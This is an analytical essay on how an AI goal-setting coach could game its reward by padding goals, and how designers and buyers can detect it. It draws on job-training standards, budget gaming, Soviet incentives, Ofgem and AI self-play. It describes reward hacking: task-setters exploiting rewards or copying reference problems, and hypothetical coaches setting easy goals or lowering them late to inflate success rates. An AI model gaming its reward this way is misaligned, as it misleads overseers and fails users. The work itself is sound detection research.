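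Even a fair adjustment for difficulty can't fix a measure that has little to do with a programme's benefit. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used data from an experiment at 16 training centres, which randomly gave applicants access to the programme or excluded them for 18 months. Trainees' jobs and wages soon after the programme didn't predict how much it had helped them in the longer run, and sometimes better early results went with smaller long-run benefits.

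Heckman and his co-authors also found little evidence that cream-skimming made the programme less efficient. Access to training raised women's earnings over 18 months by about $800 at most earnings levels, but not at all in the bottom fifth. These estimates assume that training doesn't change how people rank in earnings, but a second method without that assumption gave broadly similar results. Cream-skimming could still be unfair to the people agencies turned away. An earlier review, *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004), reports that most of the evidence shows performance management systems encouraging cream-skimming and other strategic behaviour without increasing the average benefit.

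In 2000 a new law replaced JTPA, and nearly every state dropped the formula for negotiated targets. Wisconsin's negotiators tended to settle on the easier of two options. *Setting the Standards* reports that they used the projected national average where the state's past results had been better, and usually the state's past results where those had been worse.

Over the first three years, average unemployment across the states rose from 3.9 to 5.4 per cent while the average target rose from 66 to 71 per cent. Some local offices restricted services for people who seemed less likely to get and keep a job. The downturn makes it hard to say how much of this came from dropping the formula. But the old formula took account of local unemployment, so it would at least have lowered the targets in places that lost jobs.

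### Who should estimate the difficulty

The coach should not estimate q, because it gets more credit when a goal looks hard. Courty and colleagues make the same point about case workers in *Setting the Standards*. If the government asked case workers whom they had enrolled, they would have a reason to call everyone hard to place, and nobody could check their answers. Therapists who weight goals by their own difficulty ratings have a similar conflict of interest.

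A separate forecaster should make the estimate. Like an outside goal-setter, it should have no stake in how much credit the coach gets and should get the step counts directly from the user's device. The counts should cover the several weeks before the coach's first message, because averaging over more weeks reduces chance error. For our user, that error is typically about 570 steps for a one-week average and about 280 for a four-week average.

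The designer shouldn't update the baseline with data from weeks when the user had the coach, because that would bring back the ratchet effect. Under JTPA, the department based the starting level on agencies' recent results, and the level for adult employment rose from 47 per cent in 1984 to 68 per cent in 1988.

A baseline also goes out of date, because most people probably walk more in June than in February. Tracking people who don't have the coach, ideally picked at random from a waiting list, can show how much walking changes without coaching. Even a large group of coached users is no substitute, because one coach may influence them all.

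Some conditions become known only after a goal is set. Wisconsin DWD's *Setting Negotiated and Adjusted Levels of Performance* (2026) describes how the state handles this under JTPA's successor. Before the year starts, a statistical model informs the negotiations. Afterwards, the state reruns the model with the actual participants and economic conditions, and judges local areas against the revised figure. A coach's forecaster could correct for a heatwave in the same way, but it shouldn't correct for anything the coach could have influenced, such as rest days the coach recommended.

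Difficulty is harder to estimate for new users, because the forecaster may have only a questionnaire. Suppose people who give the same answers average 5,000 steps a day, but their personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 2,000. The forecaster would give a new user a 21 per cent chance of reaching 7,000 on a given day. If she already averages 7,000 and tells the coach about her long daily dog walks, the coach can propose that number and earn +0.29 a day without getting her to walk more. The simplest protection is to withhold credit until the system has measured her steps for a few weeks without coaching. Few people who have just signed up want to wait that long, but some will already have months of step counts on their phones.

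There may be no useful data for an unusual goal, such as finishing a thesis chapter by March. People who haven't seen the coach's description of the goal could estimate the chance of meeting it from the user's history. A designer can check such estimates by seeing whether people without a coach meet about 30 per cent of the goals given a 30 per cent chance, but will rarely have enough cases.

If the coach earns no credit for unusual goals, it has an incentive to talk a student who wants to finish a thesis chapter into a step-count goal instead. The designer could give the coach the same credit for any unusual goal as it earns on average for ordinary ones, whether or not the student finishes the chapter. This removes most of the incentive to steer her, although the coach would still gain by suggesting unusual goals to users for whom it predicts below-average credit.

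### AI systems that set tasks for other systems

AI researchers have had to solve a related problem in programs that create training tasks for other programs. Rewarding the task-setter whenever the other program (the solver) succeeded would lead it to set trivial tasks, while rewarding it whenever the solver failed would lead it to set impossible ones.

In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues published in 2018, one agent did something and a second had to undo or repeat it. The first agent earned more the longer the second took than the first had. Goal GAN, from the same period, learned to generate goals that an agent reached only some of the time. In AMIGo, a later system, a teacher was rewarded when the student needed at least a minimum number of steps to reach a goal, and penalized when the student needed fewer or never reached it. The minimum rose as the student improved.

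Newer systems apply the idea to language models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing a task is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

Among tasks that the solver manages at least once, the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. A task solved in one of eight attempts gets 0.875, while a task solved in four of the eight gets 0.5. But harder tasks are also more likely to fail on every attempt and get no reward. With eight attempts, the average reward is highest when each attempt has about a 26 per cent chance of success.

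R-Zero, another system from 2025, uses a reward that peaks at one half. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the formula as

1 − 2 |p − ½|,

where p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer. A question earns nothing if the solver always gives the same answer. The formula measures how unsure the solver is and not whether it is right, and the 2026 paper criticises it as an unreliable guide to which questions teach a model to use tools.

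If we treat p as a success rate, R-Zero's formula would give our walker a goal of 5,000 steps. She reaches 5,000 on half of days, but that goal doesn't make her walk any further. The Absolute Zero formula, scored over eight days, would choose about 7,000, which happens to suit her. Neither formula accounts for what the user would have done anyway, so a coach could earn the same reward from a user who ignored the goals.

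Difficulty is an imperfect measure of a problem's value, even in training programs. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that over long training runs, the task-setter learns to exploit its reward by setting artificially complex problems that don't help the solver improve. They added a "Guide", which scores each problem by how clean and natural it is and how relevant it is to the problems the solver should eventually solve. With the Guide, a small model trained for 200 rounds solved more theorem-proving problems than a model almost a hundred times larger that had four attempts at each. A coach that makes a walk a harder goal by setting it for exactly 7.10 needs the same kind of check on whether its goals are worth meeting.

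*CompassPlay* (2026) observes that two tasks with the same success rate can differ in how much they teach. It rewards the task-setter when training on a task would change the solver in much the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. Compared with the *Absolute Zero* reward, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. In mathematics, the *Absolute Zero* reward did no better than giving the task-setter no reward (47.7 against 48.0 per cent), although the researchers ran the version without a reward only once.

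The new reward also had a loophole. In the theorem-proving experiments, the task-setter could see the reference problem, and by the 75th round, 96 per cent of its eligible proposals were near copies of it. The researchers suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of how new each proposal was. Similarly, a coach that can see the forecaster's estimates could learn where they are too low, so the designer should hide the estimates from the coach. The coach may still learn of some of these errors through the reward during training.

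A more direct method, which *CompassPlay* attributes to a system called SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and rewards the task-setter for the copy's measured improvement. This takes a lot of compute, since the researchers' version of SOAR needed 16 training runs for every step. It also can't be done with a person, because nobody can test a goal on a copy of the user.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a minimum reward for valid but simple problems, so that the task-setter doesn't lose nearly all its reward for starting with easy ones. A coaching company could give its AI coach a similar minimum credit during a beginner's first few weeks. The minimum would need a fixed end date, because a coach that could always earn it would have less reason to move on to harder goals.

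### Why half is a good success rate for a program

These training methods compare a program's attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no better attempt to reinforce. For a task that a program solves with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The program can also try the same task eight times in a row, and a failure uses only some computing time.

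A person gets one attempt at each day's goal, and someone who fails every other day may stop using the app. Walking also does people good whether or not it was hard to predict that they would reach their goal, and they don't set the goal mainly to find out whether they can reach it.

A success rate near one half can still suit some people, and the adaptive rule in the step-goal trials was designed to produce a rate fairly close to that. But a nervous beginner may need to succeed nine days out of ten.

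## Paying for the outcome or for an accurate target

A coach gains nothing by choosing easily met goals if its reward doesn't depend on whether the user meets them. A designer can reward the coach for the user's outcome, regardless of the goal. Alternatively, the designer can ask the coach to predict that outcome and reward it for accuracy.

### Leaving the goal out of the reward

In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) argued that firms should stop using budget targets to decide what managers earn. In a typical scheme, a manager gets no bonus until she reaches about 80 per cent of her target. She then receives a lump sum, and the bonus rises with her results until they reach about 120 per cent. This gives her a reason to negotiate a low target and, once it is set, to shift sales between years. If she is just short of 80 per cent, she can bring sales forward from next year. If she is too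 far short to reach it, or is close to the maximum, she can push sales into next year, where they may earn her more. Managers at one manufacturer shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time, then finished them there at great cost.

Jensen's remedy is to make pay a straight line:

pay = a + b × result,

with a and b fixed in advance. A manager who sells 1,100 units then earns the same whether her target was 1,000 or 1,200, so she has no financial reason to lie about what she can sell. The firm can still use targets for planning.

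Suppose a coach earns one point for every thousand steps its user takes. In the step-count example, it gets 5.0 points a day with a goal of 3,000, 5.5 with a goal of 6,000 and 6.5 with a goal of 8,000, so it chooses 8,000. The user meets that goal on only 16 per cent of days, but missing it doesn't reduce the coach's points unless it puts her off walking. To make sure the points reflect any such effect, the designer has to keep counting her steps after she stops using the app.

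Any reward calculated from steps alone stops padding, even if the line isn't straight, because the coach gains from changing a goal only if the change makes the user walk more. Jensen wants a straight line because bends also encourage people to move results between periods. In 2001 Chrysler paid its dealers $150 a car if they sold between about 75 and 99 per cent of a monthly target, $250 from 100 per cent and $500 from 110 per cent. If the rate applied to every car, a dealer with a target of 100 would earn $50,000 by selling 100 cars in each of two months, and $70,250 by selling 85 and then 115. Chrysler's sales fell 18 per cent that April. Jensen suspects that dealers who were going to miss the target put off sales until May, although sales across the industry also fell 10 per cent.

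A reward that flattens gradually at high step counts could be useful in coaching. Going from 3,000 steps to 5,000 probably does more for someone's health than going from 13,000 to 15,000, and the flattening would favour regular walks over occasional very long ones.

Jensen's evidence is weaker than his argument. His main estimate of the output lost to such schemes comes from the sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and calculated that output would rise by 33 to 150 per cent if the workers stopped holding back. Jensen also admits that nobody has good figures on whether gaming does more harm than ambitious goals do good. A coaching company doesn't face quite the same trade-off, because the user can keep an ambitious goal without the coach's reward depending on it.

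Goals can encourage lying even when no money is involved. In a laboratory study that Jensen describes, people who had come close to an unpaid goal lied about their performance 35 per cent of the time. The figure was 15 per cent among people in a similar position who had only been told to do their best. A coach's reward should therefore depend on sensor readings rather than the user's report.

### Problems with paying for outcomes

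Outcomes vary for many reasons besides coaching. Suppose one version of a coach gets people to walk 500 steps a day more than another version. If the standard deviation is 2,000 steps between users' personal averages and 1,500 steps between one user's daily counts, a team needs about 270 users in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in one week. If the team instead measures each user's change from their average over the four weeks before coaching, it needs about 25 in each group. The lower figure is a best case because it assumes that users' ordinary walking doesn't drift in the meantime. For outcomes such as weight, the team may also have to wait months to learn whether a goal helped.

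The coach also gets credit for walking it didn't cause. Our user's first 5,000 steps earn it 5 points a day whatever it does. That doesn't affect which goal it chooses for her, but it matters if the coach can influence who signs up, because a postman who ignores its advice would earn it more points than a beginner it has helped a great deal.

Subtracting a baseline removes most of this advantage if the designer records the baseline before the coaching begins and corrects it for the season. Paying only for outcomes that reach a threshold would bring back some of the problems with fixed goals. Medicare's ACCESS payments, for example, depend on outcomes but give no credit for a patient who just misses a target.

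Jensen's rule of thumb is that any performance measure that is a ratio is wrong, because people can improve it by shrinking the denominator. Attainment rates and average steps per active user are both ratios. A coach could raise the average number of steps by losing the users who walk least. Counting everyone who enrolled, including those who left, prevents this.

An outcome reward can also conflict with what the user wants. If she prefers a goal of 4,500 steps, the coach loses reward by agreeing, so it has a reason to keep pressing her. The designer needs a separate rule that lets her refuse. The reward also depends on recorded steps, so the coach can increase it by telling her to wear her watch around the house, even if she gets no more exercise. That advice may be worth giving once, to get a better record.

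Many goals, such as being more patient with one's children, have no outcome that a sensor can count. A coach rewarded only for steps would again have an incentive to steer users with such goals towards walking. The designer could add more measures, but Jensen warns against giving people several measures without saying how to trade them off. A coach responsible for both exercise and sleep would need to know how many steps an hour of sleep is worth. Users will disagree about that, so the designer may have to let each of them decide.

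### Rewarding what a learner can do alone

A user may walk more only while the coach keeps reminding her. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to discourage this kind of dependence by rewarding a coach for how well the learner would do without it. They describe coaching as a game between two players with different aims. The learner wants to do well now, with whatever help is available. The coach's reward is the expected value of

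r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …, with the coach's help set to zero,

where rₖ is the learner's score on the task k moments from now, and δ is a number below 1 that gives later scores less weight. Wang and colleagues call this the value of independence.

Calculating at every moment what would happen without the coach takes a lot of computing, so the researchers trained the coach with a simpler reward, given whenever a simulated learner's skill rose. Each learner had a skill level between 0 and 1 and could learn from both successes and failures. Beginners gained most from succeeding, and learners with more skill gained more from their mistakes than beginners did.

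Wang and colleagues support this simpler reward with a proof. They assume that skill never falls and that more skilled learners do better alone. Under these assumptions, if one coach makes learners at least as likely to improve as another coach does at every skill level, it also does at least as well on the value of independence.

They tested the coach on people flying a simulated racing drone through 12 gates. It mixed each person's steering with that of an expert program:

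steering = λ × expert's steering + (1 − λ) × learner's steering.

The coach chose λ, the amount of help it gave, from moment to moment. It took over completely at λ = 1 and left the learner alone at λ = 0. It gave beginners more help, and the amount changed sharply around the gates.

Nearly all of the 33 participants had rarely or never flown a drone. Each participant flew two laps alone, trained for about 40 minutes with one of three coaches, and then flew two more laps alone.

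| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to raise the learner's skill | −27.9% | −3.5 |
| Reduced its help on a fixed schedule | −11.3% | −2.0 |
| Corrected the learner as little as possible | −6.2% | −1.1 |

The abstract reports significant gains over the other two coaches, but with 11 people per coach, the differences could be due to chance (p-values from 0.09 to 0.16). Nobody practised without a coach, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice alone. The final laps came right after training, so we also don't know how long the improvement lasted.

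Everyone in the study had the same goal, to fly a set course as fast as they could, and the coach decided only how much to help. The study therefore shows that developers can train a coach with the learner's independent skill in mind, but it doesn't test whether such a coach would set good goals. An easy goal would raise this coach's reward only if it helped the person learn.

The training also depends on how the simulated users learn. If developers trained a walking coach on simulated users who always walked more when given harder goals, the coach would learn to set hard goals even if real users gave up.

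Wang and colleagues had learners fly one lap alone after every three coached laps, so the coach could update its estimate of their skill. A walking coach could similarly stop sending goals and reminders for one week a month and be rewarded for the steps taken in that week. This would fail with our user, whose average depends only on her current goal. Without a goal she goes back to 5,000 steps, so the coach would get the same reward whatever goals it had set. The method works only if coaching leaves a lasting habit or skill. Some users may also be happy to rely on a daily reminder for years, and a coach shouldn't lose reward for giving them one.

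### Paying for an accurate forecast

Soviet planners couldn't simply pay factories for their output and abolish targets, because other factories needed to know in advance how much steel would arrive. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), analysed a bonus scheme that the Soviet Union introduced in 1971 to get more honest targets. The planners suggested a target and a bonus, and the factory could then announce a higher or lower target of its own. Each unit it added to the target raised the planned bonus by β. At the end of the year, the factory earned a smaller amount α for each unit above its announced target and lost a larger amount γ for each unit below it. Leaving out a fixed sum, a factory that announces a target t and produces y receives

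βt + α(y − t) if it reaches the target, and

βt − γ(t − y) if it falls short.

Suppose α, β and γ are 1, 2 and 4. A factory that is certain to produce 100 units gets 200 by announcing 100, 190 by announcing 90, and 180 by announcing 110, so it gets the most by announcing what it will actually produce.

Now suppose the factory isn't certain what it will produce and can't affect the result. Adding one unit to the target always earns β. If the factory reaches the target anyway, it has one less unit of excess, so it gains β − α overall. If it falls short, the shortfall is one unit bigger, so it loses γ − β overall. Let p be the probability that it falls short. Raising the target pays as long as

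(1 − p)(β − α) > p(γ − β),

and the best target is the one at which the two sides are equal. Solving for p gives

p = (β − α) / (γ − α).

With weights of α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 4, the factory should announce a target that it expects to miss one time in three. Under the same weights, a coach whose user averages 5,000 steps and ignores her goals would announce about 4,350. The planners can set this probability through the weights. Soviet rules set α at least 30 per cent below β and γ at least 30 per cent above it. If both differences were exactly 30 per cent, the factory would announce a target it had an even chance of reaching.

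The scheme doesn't remove the ratchet effect, because a factory that does well may still face tougher terms in the next plan. Soviet planners intended to keep the terms fixed for five years, which reduced the problem. Snowberger (1977), in a comment also titled *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse how factories would respond if planners adjusted later targets to past results.

### When the forecast is also the user's goal

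Weitzman's basic calculation assumes that announcing a target doesn't change the result, but in coaching it is supposed to. The table shows, in thousands, what a coach would earn on an average day if its announced target were also our user's goal.

| Goal | Days on which she meets it | Her average | Payment with weights 1, 2, 4 | Payment with weights 1, 2, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,740 | 80% | 5,000 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
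| 4,350 | 67% | 5,000 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| 6,000 | 37% | 5,500 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| 7,000 | 25% | 6,000 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| 8,000 | 16% | 6,500 | 9.6 | 6.4 |

With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the coach does best by announcing 8,000. Between 5,000 and 8,000, each step added to the goal makes her walk half a step more, so the gap between the goal and her result changes by half a step. For each added step, the coach earns 2 for the higher announcement and loses half of 1 if she meets the goal or half of 4 if she misses it. Raising the goal therefore earns the coach a net 1.5 per step on days when she meets it and makes no difference on days when she misses, until she gives up.

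If the penalty is 6 instead of 4, the coach loses 1 by setting a higher goal on each day she misses it. The coach then does best by announcing a goal of about 3,740, as it would if she ignored her goals.

The goal of 8,000 makes her walk more but is a poor forecast. A designer who applied Weitzman's formula would expect her to miss it on a third of days, whereas she misses it on 84 per cent. The goal of 3,740 is an accurate forecast, but she walks no further than she would without a coach. With a penalty of 5, goals of about 3,990 and 7,020 earn the coach the same, so a slight change in the penalty could switch the coach from a high goal to a low one.

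The designer can avoid this by having the coach give the user a goal and send the designer a separate forecast. Only the forecast and the user's actual steps enter the formula. With weights of 1, 2 and 6, the coach would then set a goal of 8,000 steps and forecast about 5,240, a number she reaches on 80 per cent of days. Its reward would be 10.9, compared with 7.9 when one number serves as both goal and forecast. These figures come from a simple example, and a real coach would have to learn how each user responds.

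A coaching company would still need a reason to want the forecast. Weitzman recommends setting β to the value of a unit that the factory promised, α to the value of an unexpected unit, and γ to the cost of a promised unit that goes missing. Unexpected steel may be almost useless, and missing steel can stop production elsewhere. But a walk does the user as much good whether or not anyone predicted it, so the three weights should be equal. The formula then becomes βy, a fixed payment per step. Forecasts could still help a clinic plan appointments, or let the coach tell the user honestly how far she is likely to get.

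### Experiments with truth-inducing schemes

These payment rules are the truth-inducing schemes mentioned earlier. Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) compared one with a scheme that rewarded participants for a low budget. The truth-inducing scheme reduced padding significantly only when the superior didn't know how much participants could produce. Stevens also found much less padding under a truth-inducing scheme.

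These results suggest that rewarding accurate forecasts helps most when a coach knows something that the designer doesn't. Step counts rarely give the coach this advantage, since the designer can usually record them too. A user's remark that she is about to change jobs might, because it would alert the coach to a possible change in her walking long before the data showed it.

Weitzman shows that a manager who dislikes risk will announce a lower target than the formula predicts. *Slack in participative budgeting* (Waller, 1988) examined such a scheme together with people's attitudes to risk. A vendor with thousands of users has less reason to announce low targets out of caution.

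### Forecasts from British energy networks

Ofgem, which regulates Britain's gas and electricity networks, began using a similar idea in 2004. It sets each network company an allowance for its costs and lets the company keep part of anything it doesn't spend, which gives companies a reason to forecast high costs. Ofgem's information quality incentive was meant to counter this by paying a company more the closer its forecast came to what it later spent.

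In the round of price controls that Utility Week describes, Ofgem compared most companies' forecasts with a benchmark that gave more weight to its own estimate than to theirs. The difference between a company's forecast and the benchmark affected how much of any saving the company could keep and determined whether it received an upfront reward or penalty.

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) concluded that the incentive had not been fully effective. Over several rounds, companies had forecast higher costs than they later incurred, even though more accurate forecasts would have earned them more. Nearly all the companies wanted to keep the scheme and blamed the gap on special circumstances. Other respondents agreed with Ofgem that the scheme wasn't working and thought the rewards had been too generous.

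Companies that keep part of their savings have a reason to look for new ones after submitting a forecast, so the gap doesn't prove they padded their forecasts. But the scheme may also have been too obscure to influence them much, since a company can't easily respond to the incentive if it doesn't know what an honest forecast will earn. Companies asked Ofgem to simplify the table of payments and to publish it before they submitted their plans.

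Ofgem had also changed the terms of one round after seeing the forecasts. It lowered its own estimate of what electricity distribution companies needed to spend, which left all the companies still under review facing upfront penalties. Ofgem then moved the break-even point so that some would receive rewards. The energy supplier British Gas appealed, arguing that late changes like this would weaken companies' incentive to give their best estimates in future.

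The competition authority rejected that argument in *British Gas Trading Limited*. It accepted that Ofgem could reasonably worry about its credibility if companies lost their rewards because of a change not announced in advance. Without the adjustment, the incentive and Ofgem's lower estimate would together have cost the companies £290 million through the scheme.

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties when they train an AI coach, because they can keep the formula fixed and let the coach learn from thousands of forecasts. But a vendor that negotiates its payments with an insurer is in much the same position as the network companies, and might reasonably expect the insurer to soften the terms if the vendor's forecasts turn out badly.

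Utility Week reported that Ofgem planned to remove the information quality incentive from the next round of controls because it had failed. Ofgem turned instead to a Business Plan Incentive, which the economics consultancy Oxera (2020) describes as a reward for high-quality and ambitious plans. Six of eight companies received rewards under this incentive in a later round, according to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. The new incentive relies more on the regulator's judgement of each plan, like the outside approval of a coach's goals described earlier.

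## Testing a coach for padded goals

Someone judging a coach, such as an employer choosing between vendors, may see only its attainment rate. She should ask for a full record of every goal with its measure and deadline, every change to a goal and when it took effect, and each user's device-recorded results, starting several weeks before the coach's first message. This record is enough for the first three steps below, but the last two also require access to the coach.

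### Step one: compare each goal with a forecast

A forecaster with no stake in the coach's score predicts what each user would do without the coach. The judge then subtracts that prediction from the goal, much as Atteberry and LaCour did for teachers' targets. The walker in the step-count example averages 5,000 steps a day on her own, so a goal of 4,000 is 1,000 below the forecast and a goal of 7,000 is 2,000 above it.

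Kim, Matějka and Park (2023), in *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty*, did something similar for the earnings targets in chief executives' bonus plans at 630 American companies. They used last year's results, analysts' forecasts, the performance of similar companies and other information to predict how much each company would change its target, and treated any unexplained increase as extra difficulty.

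Their work suggests two precautions. One is that the forecast and the goal must use the same measure. Companies often define earnings differently for bonuses than analysts do, so a gap between a target and analysts' forecasts may reflect a difference in definition rather than difficulty. Similarly, a forecast based on a phone's step count would make a goal counted by a watch look harder than it is, because the phone misses steps people take while it is on their desk.

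The other precaution is to forecast the user's steps rather than the coach's usual goals. Kim and his co-authors predicted targets from how companies normally set them, so the differences between actual and predicted targets average zero. Their method can identify targets that are easier than usual, but it would miss padding that was equal across all companies.

A goal below the forecast isn't proof of padding. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that chief executives got easier targets when they were more entrenched, but also when markets were uncertain and when companies had more reason to fear losing them. A coach could likewise set an easy goal because a user's weeks are unpredictable or because she seems about to quit.

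### Step two: compare attainment and outcomes with what would have happened anyway

The judge next compares the share of goals that users met with the share they would have met without the coach, and their outcomes with the baseline. For our user, two coaches would look like this:

| Coach's goal | Goals met | Forecast without the coach | Average steps | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 75% | 75% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
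| 7,000 | 25% | 9% | 6,000 | 5,000 |

Judged only by how often she meets her goals, the first coach is three times as good as the second, but only the second gets her to walk more. If users meet many goals at about the rate the forecaster expected, and their outcomes don't improve, the coach is probably padding its goals.

The results are harder to interpret when users meet their goals more often than forecast. If users also walk more, the coach is probably helping them. If they don't, the coach may be using information the forecaster lacked to choose goals.

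The judge also needs a comparison group of uncoached users to account for seasonal effects. She should check different groups of users separately, because a coach that pads goals for only a few users can still look normal on average.

### How many goals are enough

Suppose the forecaster expected users to meet 65 per cent of their goals and they met 75 per cent. If the goals are independent, the standard error of the attainment rate is

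√(0.65 × 0.35 / n),

where n is the number of goals. With 400 goals, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the ten-point gap is 4.2 standard errors and chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 50 goals, the gap is only 1.5 standard errors, and chance could easily explain it.

Repeated goals from one user count for less because her results tend to go the same way. If the forecaster doesn't know that she has bought a dog, she will probably beat the forecast every week, and eight weekly successes will reveal little more than one. With m goals per user and a correlation of ρ between the results for any two of them, n goals are worth about

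n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the 400 goals come from 50 users with eight goals each, and ρ is 0.3, they are worth about 129 independent goals. The gap is then 2.4 standard errors. If each user either met all her goals or missed them all, the 400 goals would be worth only 50.

These figures assume the forecast is exact. If the true figure was 70 per cent, half the gap comes from a forecasting error, and collecting more goals won't remove that error.

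The same 50 users can provide clearer evidence about steps. Suppose the judge has data from four weeks before the coaching and eight weeks during it, both for these users and for 50 uncoached people. Suppose also that people's ordinary averages drift between the two periods with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps. A gain of 1,000 steps a day, like the one from the 7,000-step goal, would then be about 4.7 standard errors.

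### Step three: look for traces of late changes

If results cluster just above the goal, someone may have adjusted the result or the goal to fit. In *Compensation goals and firm performance*, Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2016) looked for this clustering in 5,810 bonus and share awards to chief executives at 974 American companies. They subtracted each target from the company's reported result and sorted the differences into narrow bins. If nobody had been aiming at the targets, the number of results should have changed smoothly from one bin to the next.

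The number of results jumped at the target (p = 0.01). In random samples of 50 results, the bin just above the target contained an average of 0.45 more results than the bin just below it. This difference is less than 1 per cent of the sample, so a judge with a few hundred goals could easily miss it. When the researchers tested each measure separately, the jump was clear for earnings per share (p = 0.01) but not for sales or profit (p = 0.41 and 0.46).

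Companies that just beat their earnings-per-share targets had used more of the accounting adjustments that can inflate reported profit than companies that just missed, and had increased research spending less. But Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate managed results from those achieved by executives working very hard when they were close to the target.

The jump disappeared when the target depended on how other companies performed. *Get the Money* (2020) likewise found no clustering in 1,317 awards of this kind, although the executives' pay rose abruptly at the target. Executives can't easily finish just above a number that nobody knows until the period is over.

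Users know their goals, so results that cluster just above a goal may simply show that users are trying to meet it. Our user goes round the block when she is within 500 steps of her goal, so with a goal of 6,000 she would turn 13 per cent of her days from near misses into successes. Results may also cluster there because people like round numbers. The judge can check this by seeing whether the results of users who had a different goal also cluster just above 6,000.

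A judge can learn more about the coach from clustering by comparing results with the original goals as well as the latest ones. If results cluster only above the latest goals, the coach has probably been moving goals to fit the results. But a goal that was too low from the start doesn't necessarily cause clustering. For example, with a goal of 4,000, our user's results spread smoothly around 5,000.

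The judge should therefore also list every reduction, with how much time was left and how far behind the user was. Suppose users met 50 of 100 weekly goals as originally set. If the coach lowered 30 of the others in the last two days of the week and users then met 25 of those, it would report a success rate of 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent on the original goals.

When the coach changes the measure, the judge can apply the new measure to the user's data from before the coaching. A switch from 7,000 steps to "went for a walk" is suspicious if the user was already going for a walk every day.

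A coach will sometimes lower a goal to be kind to the user. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) describes a language-model coach that helped university students set goals. The coach told one student that "opening the presentation alone is a win on heavy days". In a log, this could look like a coach replacing a hard goal with a trivial one. But the developers had instructed the coach to be supportive, and that instruction would be enough to explain the remark.

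### Step four: change the reward and see whether the goals change

To test whether a reward leads to easier goals, developers can train several copies of a coach that differ only in their reward. Some copies earn credit when users meet their goals, and others earn it for the steps users take. The developers give every copy the same stored user histories and record the first goal it proposes. If the copies rewarded for met goals propose 4,500 steps on average and the others propose 6,000, the reward probably caused the difference. Developers need several copies for each reward because two coaches trained with the same reward can also propose different goals.

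This test doesn't show which goal is better for users. It also covers only the first goal each copy proposes, because a stored history contains no user replies to that proposal. Developers can study later goals by randomly assigning real users to the different copies.

An employer usually can't retrain a vendor's coach. The employer could compare customers who pay for met goals with customers who pay a flat fee, but the two groups' employees may differ. It is easier to tell a trained coach that it will earn credit for met goals, but this tests how the coach responds to an instruction, not what it learned in training.

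Existing logs can sometimes help test a coach. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used records from a deployed health coach to compare policies, such as when the coach should use its tools. A judge could compare ways of setting goals by giving more weight to the occasions when the coach happened to propose the goal another policy would have set. This works only if the coach's proposals varied. If the coach always gave inactive users a goal of 4,500 steps, the logs can't show what would have happened with 6,000.

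If developers use a language model to play the same user with each version of a coach, the model may play a different person each time, even when given the same description. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, illustrate this with two health coaches and a simulated 30-year-old man. If a coach talks about exercise in technical terms, the model may start to play a serious athlete, while a coach that speaks more generally may get someone less active. A coach that proposes 8,000 steps could therefore seem to work better than one that proposes 4,000 only because the model played fitter users with it.

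To detect this, Lin and her co-authors asked simulated users about things the conversation couldn't have changed. In one experiment, an assistant either praised or criticised a film, and the researchers then asked the users about their race, their politics and whether they had heard of the film before. With most of the models tested, the answers differed noticeably depending on what the assistant had said.

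Adding details to the user's description often reduced the problem, especially when the details were relevant to the experiment. General details such as income and education sometimes made it worse at first. For a walking coach, the obvious detail to add is how much the person walked last month. The judge can also ask about other fixed facts afterwards, such as whether the user ran at school, and check that the answers don't depend on the coach.

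### Step five: try simulated users whose ability is known

The judge can test the coach on simulated users, whose abilities she decides in advance, because nobody knows for certain how much real users could have done. She might create users who could reach 5,000, 7,000 or 9,000 steps with good coaching, give the coach a few weeks of data on each, and see whether its goals rise with their ability. If the most able users still have goals of 4,500 steps after three months, the coach is setting their goals too low.

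A language model does not reliably stay within the ability it is told to have. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading tests. One group of pupils answered 68.7 per cent of questions correctly. The models, told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, got between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent right. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did. Limiting how much of each text a model could remember brought its results closer to the pupils'.

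*Too Smart for Its Own Good* (2026) calls this problem "competence leakage" and studies it in conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils. A simulated walker could have the same problem if the model playing her makes excellent plans and never forgets them. The judge can avoid some of this problem by using a simple program to calculate the walker's steps and a language model only to write her messages. The judge then knows her ability exactly but still has to assume how she responds to goals.

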